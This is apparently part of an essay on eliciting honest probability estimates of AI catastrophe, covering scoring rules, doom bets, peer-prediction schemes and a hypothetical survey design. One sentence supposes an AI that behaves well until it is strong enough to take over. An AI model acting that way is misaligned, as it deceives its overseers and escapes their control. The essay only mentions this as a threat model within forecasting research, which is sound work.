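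These figures assume the fee is all the money Nora has. If she also had $10,000 in savings and considered her total wealth, her best report at a credence of 5% would be 5.04%. In experiments, people distort their reports much more than that, even for small sums, so they evidently don't treat the payment as a small addition to their wealth.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Nora's dislike of risk would stop mattering if only two payments were possible. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) describes a scheme in which she would win either a fixed prize or nothing, and her report would affect only her chance of winning. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. If she reports a flood probability of r, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the river floods and 1 − r² if it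 doesn't. Whatever the prize is worth to her, she should want the highest overall chance of winning it, and an honest report gives her that.

To test this, Hossain and Okui told 153 students in Japan how many balls of each colour an urn contained and asked how likely a particular draw was, so the correct answers were known. The students' answers were more accurate when the payment was a lottery. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout also found that lottery payment made people behave as if they were neutral about risk.

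Hossain and Okui had dropped some outlying answers and shown each student both schemes. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) kept every answer and tested the schemes on separate groups, with 120 participants in all. Risk-averse people missed the correct probability by an average of 15 percentage points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the lottery. Their reports were also closer to 50% under the quadratic rule. Risk-neutral people were about equally accurate under both.

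Another remedy is to measure a forecaster's distortion and undo it. If Nora says 15% in a practice round for events that she knows have a 5% chance, an experimenter can translate her 15% for the flood back into 5%. Theo Offerman and three colleagues tested such a correction in 2009. Hossain and Okui object that the correction takes time, and that a forecaster's attitude to risk might be different in the practice round.

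The translation also fails if several credences lead to the same report. The 93 participants in the 2009 experiment said exactly 50% about 15% of the time, although that was the correct answer only 5% of the time. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, trace this to *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 50% pays the same whatever happens. Suppose Nora treats that safe payment as her starting point and feels losses two and a half times as strongly as gains. She should then say 50% whenever her credence is between 29% and 71%, and about 12% when it is 5%.

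Offerman and Palley's solution is to shrink the losses in the payment table. Dividing Nora's losses by two and a half would make honest reporting her best choice again. They used the same adjustment for everybody, based on earlier estimates of how strongly people feel losses, and it produced reports close to the correct probabilities. Measuring each person's loss aversion separately didn't improve the results.

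### When explaining the rule backfires

All these schemes assume that people who understand the payments will respond as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this for the lottery scheme with a question whose answer was obvious. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn, such as 8 in 10, then asked them to report it. They told every student that an accurate answer would give the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but showed only some exactly how their report affected their chance of winning.

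The students who saw the details gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the correct answer wasn't 50%, the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the students who saw the details tended to err towards 50%.

The chances of winning the prize show why honesty is unattractive. A student who thinks there is an 80% chance that the urn is red, and says so, has a 96% chance of winning if it is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she says 70% instead, these become 91% and 51%. She loses 5 points in one case and gains 15 in the other, which looks like a good trade unless she remembers that red is four times as likely. Her overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. One student wrote that always saying 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport, and giving students a calculator for their overall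 chance of winning reduced wrong answers only to 32.5%.

The temptation is greatest for rare events. Someone who believes 1% but says 11% raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. If a regulator paid an expert this way to forecast rare AI accidents, she might therefore overstate a small risk by a factor of ten while barely reducing her overall chance of winning.

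Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women. They found the same difference when they hid the payment details, but it disappeared when they showed them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, went on to review other tests and concluded that the most popular schemes discourage honest reports. Simply asking people to introspect may be as accurate for online studies, and cheaper, according to the experiments summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

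An experimenter can pay forecasters for accuracy without explaining the payment rule. Danz and colleagues told the less informed students that they could ask for the exact rule afterwards, and only one of 60 did. But this works only if forecasters trust the experimenter and don't work out the rule themselves. When students saw their chances of winning after each round, they began to misreport more often. A professional who forecasts for money every week would surely notice how the payments work too.

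### Forecasters with something else to lose

Nora didn't own a house by the river, so she had no stake in the event she was forecasting. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler asked in 1988 what happens when a forecaster does have a stake, in an article that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. If she has none, lottery payment reveals her credence, and so does the quadratic rule once the payments are small enough. Neither method works if she has a stake and the value she places on an extra dollar depends on how wealthy she is.

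Greta, the orchard owner, thinks there is a 5% chance of a frost and would get four times as much good from a dollar after one. Under lottery payment, winning the prize is also worth four times as much to her if the frost comes. Her best report is therefore 17%, matching the 17 cents she would pay for a $1 insurance ticket. Economists call this *hedging*, because she uses the forecast to offset a possible loss elsewhere. The lottery corrects for how she values different amounts of money, but the same prize is still more useful to her without a crop than with one.

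Kadane and Winkler found an even more extreme result for a market in equilibrium, where forecasters paid for accuracy should report the market price, whatever they believe. Suppose forecasters can freely trade frost tickets at 17 cents. Someone who thinks the chance of frost is 5% will sell tickets, and will have to pay out if there is a frost. Each sale would leave her poorer after a frost, which makes a dollar then more valuable to her, so she stops selling when one more ticket is worth exactly 17 cents to her. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% will buy tickets until the same is true of him. If an experimenter now offers either of them a small payment for accuracy, both should report 17% because they have already traded on their beliefs, and the experimenter learns only the market price.

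### A score that nobody collects

An AI researcher has a stake in extinction that no experimenter can offset. Under lottery payment, her best report equals the price she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if doom occurs, so the less she values money after doom, the lower her best report. If that money is worthless to her, only the payment without doom counts, and her expected payoff is (1 − p) × (1 − r²), where p is the probability she assigns to doom and r is the probability she reports. This is highest when r = 0, so a forecaster who cares only about the payment should report zero whether she believes the probability is 1% or 90%.

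Harsher penalties wouldn't help. Even the infinite penalty for a wrong "0%" forecast, which worried Narayanan and Kapoor, would apply only after extinction, when no forecaster would be alive to bear it.

The measured correction also fails, because if every credence leads to a report of zero, that report can't be translated back into any particular credence. Real forecasters give positive probabilities of extinction, so this kind of payment can't be determining their answers. They may be answering honestly because someone asked them to, or from one of the other motives that lead people to say 10%.

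### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist can still benefit from a bet if the optimist pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface (Caplan, 2017).

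Let X be the payment now, Y the repayment, and d the value to the pessimist of a dollar in 2030, if the world survives, compared with a dollar in 2017. He gains X for certain and expects to lose (1 − p) × d × Y. If money is his only motive, he should accept when

X ≥ (1 − p) × d × Y, which means p ≥ 1 − X/(dY).

If the pessimist values future dollars as much as present ones, d is 1 and accepting the bet implies a credence in doom of at least 50%. If d is 0.6, which corresponds to discounting the future by about 4% a year, the minimum falls to 17%. If d is 0.5 or less, he should accept even if he is sure the world will survive. An observer therefore no longer has to know what money would be worth after doom, but she does have to know how impatient the pessimist is.

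The same trick works for a whole scoring rule, with the same weakness. An experimenter could pay Nora 2r − r² dollars today for a report of r on doom, and ask for 2r dollars back if the world survives. Apart from a fixed dollar, this is the quadratic rule with the doom payment made early. Her best report is

r = 1 − d × (1 − p).

If d is 1, her best report equals her credence. If d is 0.6 and her credence is 5%, she should report 43%, so paying her before the event makes her overstate the risk. Paying her after the event would have made her report zero.

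Caplan saw the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. *Betting on bad futures* likewise concludes that the way to bet on the world ending soon is to borrow. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 4% above inflation, he would have owed about $167 in 2030 instead of $200. That loan would have been better for him at any P(doom), so he would have needed a reason other than the financial terms to choose the bet.

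Yudkowsky had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, and Yudkowsky joked that he made this bet to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He added that it didn't "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". An observer who applied the formula would therefore have been wrong to take the resulting 50% as his credence for doom by 2030.

### Publicity and default

A larger bet might be more serious. In 2024 a donor sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, because PauseAI supporter Greg Colbourn agreed to return €20,000 plus inflation if he or an heir was alive at the end of 2027. According to the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought he had about an even chance of not having to pay. That matches the 50% the formula gives without discounting.

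But Colbourn also wrote that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. That puts d at 10/19 or less, and the minimum credence at

1 − 10/(10/19 × 20) = 5%.

On his own values, then, someone only a tenth as worried could have accepted the same terms. He said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. The formula counts publicity as extra cash, so if it had been worth another €10,000 to him, he should have accepted at any credence. One commenter complained that bets people make for publicity obscure what they believe. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, partly because he hoped his investments would more than double if the world survived.

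The optimist also has to worry about repayment, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Colbourn's opponent calculated that the bet would beat investing in shares if he could expect to get back at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe, and he guessed that he would get 90%. Ignoring discounting, a pessimist who privately thinks there is a 30% chance he will never have to pay, even if the world survives, should accept Yudkowsky's terms once his probability of extinction reaches 29%, instead of 50%.

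Collateral would protect the optimist but make the bet pointless for the pessimist. If Colbourn had locked away €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he would have tied up more money than he raised. He considered offering his house as collateral, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

Shortening the bet reduces the effect of impatience. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that he has paid Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030. Because the bet has under four years to run, a discount of 4% a year lowers the minimum credence only from 50% to about 42%, compared with 17% in the 2017 bet. Publicity and the risk of default matter as much as before.

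Caplan adds that he has never met a "doomer" who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This argument has some force against a person who expects doom within four years, though Colbourn had borrowed against his cryptocurrency. It has much less force against Hubinger, because a 10% chance of extinction over a decade only makes a loan at 6% feel like one at 4.9%, and few people would remortgage their house for that.

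### Markets on doom and its neighbours

A prediction market lets many people trade $1 tickets on an event. A ticket on extinction should cost nothing there too, but a campaigner or a joker might buy some anyway. Suppose they push the price to 10 cents, and a ticket on survival costs 90 cents. A trader who buys the survival ticket and collects $1 four years later earns about 2.7% a year. If she can earn 4% elsewhere, she won't buy the survival ticket and correct the price, even if she is certain that humanity will survive.

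Fear of extinction can also distort markets on other questions. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if governments halt the construction of large AI data centres. A trader thinks this is 20% likely. She expects to be safe if it happens, but sees a 50% chance of dying before she can spend her winnings if it doesn't. She should pay up to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33,

or 33 cents, because a dollar is more use to her in the world where the halt happens. If traders like her set the price, a newspaper would report a 33% chance of a halt that none of them believed in.

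Bets work better when both sides expect to be alive to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even at a credence of 20%, or 33% if they expect a dollar to be worth only half as much to them after such a boom. Either way, the bet shows roughly how likely they think explosive growth is if people survive to settle it. If AI kills everyone first, neither side pays, so the odds don't show how likely they think that is.

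## Asking for beliefs when the outcome cannot be scored

Since nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, an experimenter can instead reward her for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say, which can be checked within a week. Economists and psychologists have designed many schemes of this kind for other questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if the government had adopted it.

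### Predicting each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into two teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other team's median. The organiser can pay as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about the year 2100. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the evidence carefully, her best guess about their answer should also be her best guess about the truth.

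People who are rewarded for agreeing can agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and that they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, and the others know that somebody will. If they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the modelling too.

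In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the idea in an online survey of 1,284 people. Participants forecast ten outcomes that would be known by the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third had a chance of winning $100 in a random draw. The table gives errors in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower numbers are better.

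| Group | People | Median error | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did almost exactly as well as people who tried to be right, and both did better than people with nothing to gain from accuracy. On a second measure, which also accounted for participants' stated uncertainty, the prizes for accuracy worked slightly better.

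Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting the answers of experts, not of each other. The experts were competing to be accurate, so real outcomes gave them a reason to be honest, and having to predict their answers gave the participants a reason to be honest too. No panel can provide that incentive for questions about extinction. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters did predict each other's answers, on how 13 possible policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Their estimates were fairly similar, but nobody could check them.

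A shared habit of caution would also produce similar estimates. Suppose everyone on both teams believes the risk of extinction is 4% but multiplies it by 2.5 to be safe, as Ben did. Each person expects the other team's median to be 10%, says 10%, and receives the full payment. A newcomer who honestly said 4% would miss by 6 percentage points and lose money.

Caring about the truth helps only a little. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster wants to be right as well as to win, and reports a weighted average:

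report = (α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from others)/(α + π),

where α is how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. If π is three times α, the newcomer who believes 4% will say 8.5%. A bigger prize would make her work harder, but it would also bring her report closer to 10%.

Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may expect each other to be biased. Their answer is to choose people with excellent records, who have no reason to expect bias from one another. This is persuasive for elections and oil prices, where anyone who habitually added a margin to their forecasts would soon have a poor record. It is less persuasive for extinction, because of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a good record on other questions doesn't rule out exaggerating rare dangers.

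The method also discourages people from using information that only they have. An employee of an AI company who had seen an alarming test of an unreleased model would score best by ignoring it, since the other team wouldn't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help when a company keeps the evidence secret.

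Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend asking forecasters for both their own probability and their prediction of the other team's. They also advise caution about scores for these predictions, trusting them only where they prove useful, for instance by predicting things that people can check. Asking for both numbers would help with Elif, who believed 20% but repeated her colleagues' 10%, because she could give 20% as her own view and 10% as her prediction. An organiser who asked only for the prediction would not learn about the 20%.

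### Surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different scheme in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will choose each answer. She earns more if her own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. In its simplest version,

score = ln(aₖ/mₖ) + Σ aⱼ × ln(yⱼ/aⱼ).

Here k is the answer she chose, aₖ is the share of people who chose it, and mₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second part is a sum over all possible answers j, where yⱼ is her prediction of the share who chose j. It is zero if her predictions are exact and negative otherwise, so she has a reason to predict as well as she can.

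For example, a survey might ask AI researchers whether the chance of extinction by AI this century is above 5%. Suppose they all start out thinking that the share of researchers who privately believe it is above 5% is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. Each then treats her own opinion as evidence of what the others believe. A researcher who thinks the answer is yes now considers the 60% case three times as likely as the 20% case, so she predicts that 50% will say yes. One who thinks the answer is no considers the 60% case half as likely as the 20% case, so she predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the first part of the score is as follows.

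| Share who say yes | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

The researcher who thinks yes expects to score 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. The one who thinks no expects 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes. Both expect a higher score for answering honestly, because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do.

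However, the formula uses only the pattern of answers, so it can't show what people mean by them. Lehmann notes that even the most elaborate schemes of this type can't distinguish honest answers from everyone saying the opposite. If all the researchers said no when they thought yes, and yes when they thought no, and expected each other to do so, they would earn the same scores as if they had answered honestly. Similarly, if researchers customarily say "above 5%" out of caution whenever they believe the probability is above 2%, someone who believes it is 3% will usually do best to follow the custom.

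Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for questions without checkable answers and found too little evidence to recommend any of them yet for science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that experimenters didn't explain them to participants. In nearly every test of the truth serum, they just told participants that honest answers would earn more. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to hooking people up to a fake lie detector.

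The assurance seems to make people somewhat more honest. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, 40% of students voted to donate money to a public good when the vote was real. When the vote was hypothetical, 81% said they would donate, or 66% if the experimenters had first told them that honesty would pay. In another, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the gift was real. When it was hypothetical, they said they would give 77%, or 47% after hearing the assurance.

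A similar promise might discourage researchers from exaggerating a P(doom) for effect. But the promise can be false, because honesty pays best under the truth serum only if everyone else is honest, and AI researchers could discover this by looking up the formula. Understanding the payments doesn't necessarily make people more honest. In a 2014 experiment with a related scheme, participants who could see the payments soon learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than people who received a flat fee.

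Another way to avoid waiting for the outcome is a *self-resolving prediction market*. People trade tickets on extinction, but the organiser closes the market at a random moment and pays the last price for every ticket. The tickets are worth something because the money arrives while people are alive to spend it. But traders have to predict what later traders will pay rather than whether extinction will happen. A trader who thinks the probability of extinction is 2% gains nothing by selling at 10 cents if she expects the price to stay there, so the price could remain at 10 cents even if nobody believes the probability is 10%.

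Lehmann describes two experiments with self-resolving markets. In one, traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn after each had privately seen a few draws, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed how the two markets differed. In the other experiment, with 78 participants, the self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate than an ordinary market and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. A fairer test for P(doom) would give all the traders a reason to exaggerate, to see whether the price followed the evidence or the exaggeration.

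### Events that come sooner

Forecasters who share a bias can't correct one another, so a scheme called *choice-matching* relies on events instead. It links people's payment for answering an uncheckable question to forecasts that can be checked. For example, a researcher might say whether her P(doom) is above 5%, then forecast whether an AI accident will cause $1 billion of damage by 2028. Her payment depends partly on the accuracy of her own accident forecast and partly on the accuracy of accident forecasts by people who gave the same answer about doom. If she is sincerely worried, she should want to be in the worried group, because she expects its members to forecast accidents best.

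This method works only if respondents see a firm connection between the two questions. Lehmann reports a study in Warsaw that paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their support for planting trees. In a separate survey, only 54% of respondents thought that people who wanted more of one would also want more of the other, and 25% thought they would want less.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better connections by asking people what would change their minds. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability considerably. The researchers turned the replies into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the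 probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event did or did not happen.

A question is informative if its answer will, on average, change the forecaster's estimate a lot. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at 2%. A certain kind of accident has a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 11%, while its absence would lower it to 1%. Learning whether it happens will change her estimate by an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. For an event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average change is less than 0.1 points.

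Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. Even the most informative question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, provided only 6.3% of the information that a perfect question would. These results are preliminary because they rest on eight forecasters' quick guesses about very small probabilities.

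Questions like these can reveal some hidden margins. Suppose Ben, who says 10%, gives a 20% chance of a serious accident by 2030. He adds that he would put extinction at 12% after such an accident and at 2% without one. His present probability should then be

0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%,

which is what he believes. He has added his margin to the headline number and forgotten to add it to the others. If he had been careful enough to multiply both of them by 2.5, giving 30% and 5%, they would average 10% and the check would find nothing. Still, he would have committed himself to saying 5% in 2031 if no accident happened. If he went on saying 10%, an interviewer could ask why, although he might have a good answer.

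A newer project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), collects forecasts of both small and large harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it in September. Its forecasters are four leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They do their own web research and update their forecasts weekly, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The table shows the models' median probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity, next to the median from the institute's human experts, who answered a similar question in May and June.

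| Deadline | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts differed considerably. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The models also gave probabilities for lesser harms, such as incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford thinks that because people can observe whether these harms happen, they may be informative about the larger risks.

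Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, 10% for 10,000 deaths and 2% for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the accident a fifth as likely. Continuing the pattern to 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, gives roughly 0.004%. If she instead says 6%, she may expect the largest disaster to have a different cause, such as AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Or she may be adding a margin because the outcome is so terrible. Comparing her forecasts with actual accidents would show whether she exaggerates the chance of smaller disasters, but it would not reveal a margin that she adds only for the worst outcomes.

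AI models don't earn salaries or campaign for laws, which removes some of the usual reasons for a slanted estimate. But like the models in Kauk's survey, they may be repeating published estimates, including any exaggeration. Their skill at ordinary questions also may not carry over to this one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the institute tested them about a year ago. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Earlier this summer, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems this year, and it has since done so.

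Alexander also explains why a conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Voters might be most likely to elect Democrats when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy could follow a Democratic victory that didn't cause it. Similarly, governments may be most likely to halt AI development after a frightening accident. A forecaster who strongly favours a halt could therefore give a higher P(doom) if one happens. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem in their COVID-19 study by asking what would happen if the government adopted each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

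### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever the answers to those two added questions leave unaccounted for is ignorance.

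Suppose a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one. The evidence against is 2/6, and the ignorance is 3/6. Lohn writes this as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A star is *plausible* to the degree 4/6, the share of sides that have or could have one. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a star by the total evidence for and against, which gives 1/3.

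A P(doom) of 25% could then come from very different states of mind.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 99.7% | 25% |

The person in the top row knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the person in the bottom row knows almost nothing and so can hardly rule it out. A minister might spend money on precautions after hearing the first answer and on research after hearing the second. Lohn adds that people who say 25% may mean that the evidence for catastrophe is 0.25 and that they don't know about the rest, which would be [0.25, 0, 0.75] rather than a probability.

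Lohn applies this to a study in which a worried group put the risk at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The two groups could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it. This would be the case if the worried group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Nobody asked the groups for their triplets, so this is only a possibility, but a follow-up question might reveal such a pattern.

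The probability formula is the weakest part of the proposal. It divides the unknown part in the same proportion as the known part, which is a strong assumption when the known part is 0.4% of the total. If the person in the bottom row split the unknown part evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her credence would be 0.001 + 0.498, or 49.9%. The formula also gives 100% to anyone with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, including the person with [0.25, 0, 0.75]. The triplet therefore doesn't determine a credence, so a survey still has to ask for one.

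Several experts' answers are also hard to combine. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief is ignorance, their combined certainty is 32%, because both have evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined certainty of 4.2%. Lohn admits that such strange and varied results are an important shortcoming. People also have less practice answering these questions than giving probabilities, so their answers may be less accurate.

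The proposal wouldn't stop a campaigner from overstating the evidence. It even supplies a new number to campaign with, since the person in the bottom row could truthfully tell a newspaper that catastrophe is "99.7% plausible". But it would let someone like Chloe, who said 10% because it was the top of her range, report her credence and her uncertainty separately.

### A survey with four questions

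A survey could combine several of these ideas. In the following hypothetical design, the organisers ask 4,000 AI researchers about one event, that an AI system shuts down a large country's electricity grid for at least a week before the end of 2030. Each respondent answers four questions:

1. What is your best guess of the probability?
2. What are the lowest and highest probabilities you would consider reasonable?
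3. What is the highest probability you would tolerate if reducing it meant delaying new AI models by a year?
4. If a minister asked you for a single number, what would you say?

The fourth question comes much later than the first, as in the hospice study, so that respondents don't just repeat themselves. The organisers also toss two coins for each respondent. The first determines how bad the blackout would be. In the mild version, hospitals and waterworks have backup power and almost nobody dies. In the severe version, they have none and a million people die. The second coin determines whether the organisers publish the answers under the respondent's name or keep them anonymous. The averages below are invented.

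| Version | Best guess | Top of the range | Number for the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, anonymous | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Mild, named | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Severe, anonymous | 11% | 19% | 15% |
| Severe, named | 16% | 23% | 19% |

Among anonymous respondents, the best guess is 3 points higher when the blackout is deadly. The event is the same in both versions, so the 3 points estimate how much caution raises the best guess, as in the experiments with poisoned apples. These respondents then add 4 points for the minister, compared with 1 point in the mild version.

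The third question helps divide those 4 points. Suppose 60% of the anonymous respondents in the severe version give a best guess above the risk they would tolerate, which means they want something done. They add 6 points for the minister on average, while the other 40% add 1 point. Everyone has a reason to be cautious when advising on a deadly blackout, but only the first group has a reason to frighten the minister into acting. So the 1 point that both groups add could be caution, and the first group's extra 5 points could be advocacy, which averages 0.6 × 5 = 3 points across all respondents. The minister's 15% would then consist of 8 points of belief, 4 of caution and 3 of advocacy.

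A second test is whether people with wider ranges add more to their estimate when they report to the minister. Caution should have this effect, as with the patient guessing what her doctor meant. A campaigner adds whatever will persuade the minister, which needn't depend on the range. The organisers could also count how many respondents, like Chloe, give the minister exactly the top of their range.

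Publishing answers under respondents' names raises the best guess by 1 point in the mild version and 5 in the severe one. The difference of 4 points suggests that people exaggerate for an audience when the stakes are high. But they may also be trying to avoid blame for missing a disaster, rather than to change policy. Employees of AI companies might lower their numbers instead. If half the respondents added 6 points and the other half subtracted 6, the average wouldn't change, so the organisers should also look at the spread of answers.

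People who dislike publicity may also refuse to take part once they learn that their names will appear. If less worried researchers refuse more often than worried ones, the named group's average will rise even though nobody has changed an answer. The organisers can reduce this problem by asking everyone to accept either arrangement before the coin toss.

Splitting the respondents by how much risk they tolerate has a similar weakness, since nobody assigned the tolerances at random. People who tolerate little risk may be more cautious in general and add a larger margin for that reason. It would help if the organisers used a third coin toss to pick half of the respondents and told them that the minister will add a safety margin to whatever they say. A cautious adviser then has no need to add one, but a campaigner still has a reason to exaggerate.

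The survey would have to be large. If answers varied as much as they did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and each of the four groups had 1,000 people, the difference between two group averages would typically be off by about 1 point by chance. With 100 people in each group, it would be off by more than 3 points, as much as the estimated effect of caution. Comparisons between one person's best guess and her number for the minister would probably be less noisy, because each person serves as her own control.

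Even a very large survey would miss some of the caution. A researcher who adds 3 points to every AI risk, mild or severe, would add them in all four versions, and the survey would count those points as belief. Some respondents might also sincerely think a blackout less likely when it would be deadlier, because the government would guard the grid more carefully. That belief would partly hide the effect of caution. Because the minister is imaginary, the answers show only what respondents think they would say.

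The organisers couldn't run the same experiment on extinction, because there is no mild version of it. They would have to assume that people treat extinction as they treat a deadly blackout, and even then they would have to choose whether to correct by subtraction or division. The invented respondents raised their best guess from 8% to 11%, an increase of 3 points or a factor of 1.375. If one of them put extinction at 4%, subtracting 3 points would give a credence of 1%, and dividing by 1.375 would give 2.9%.
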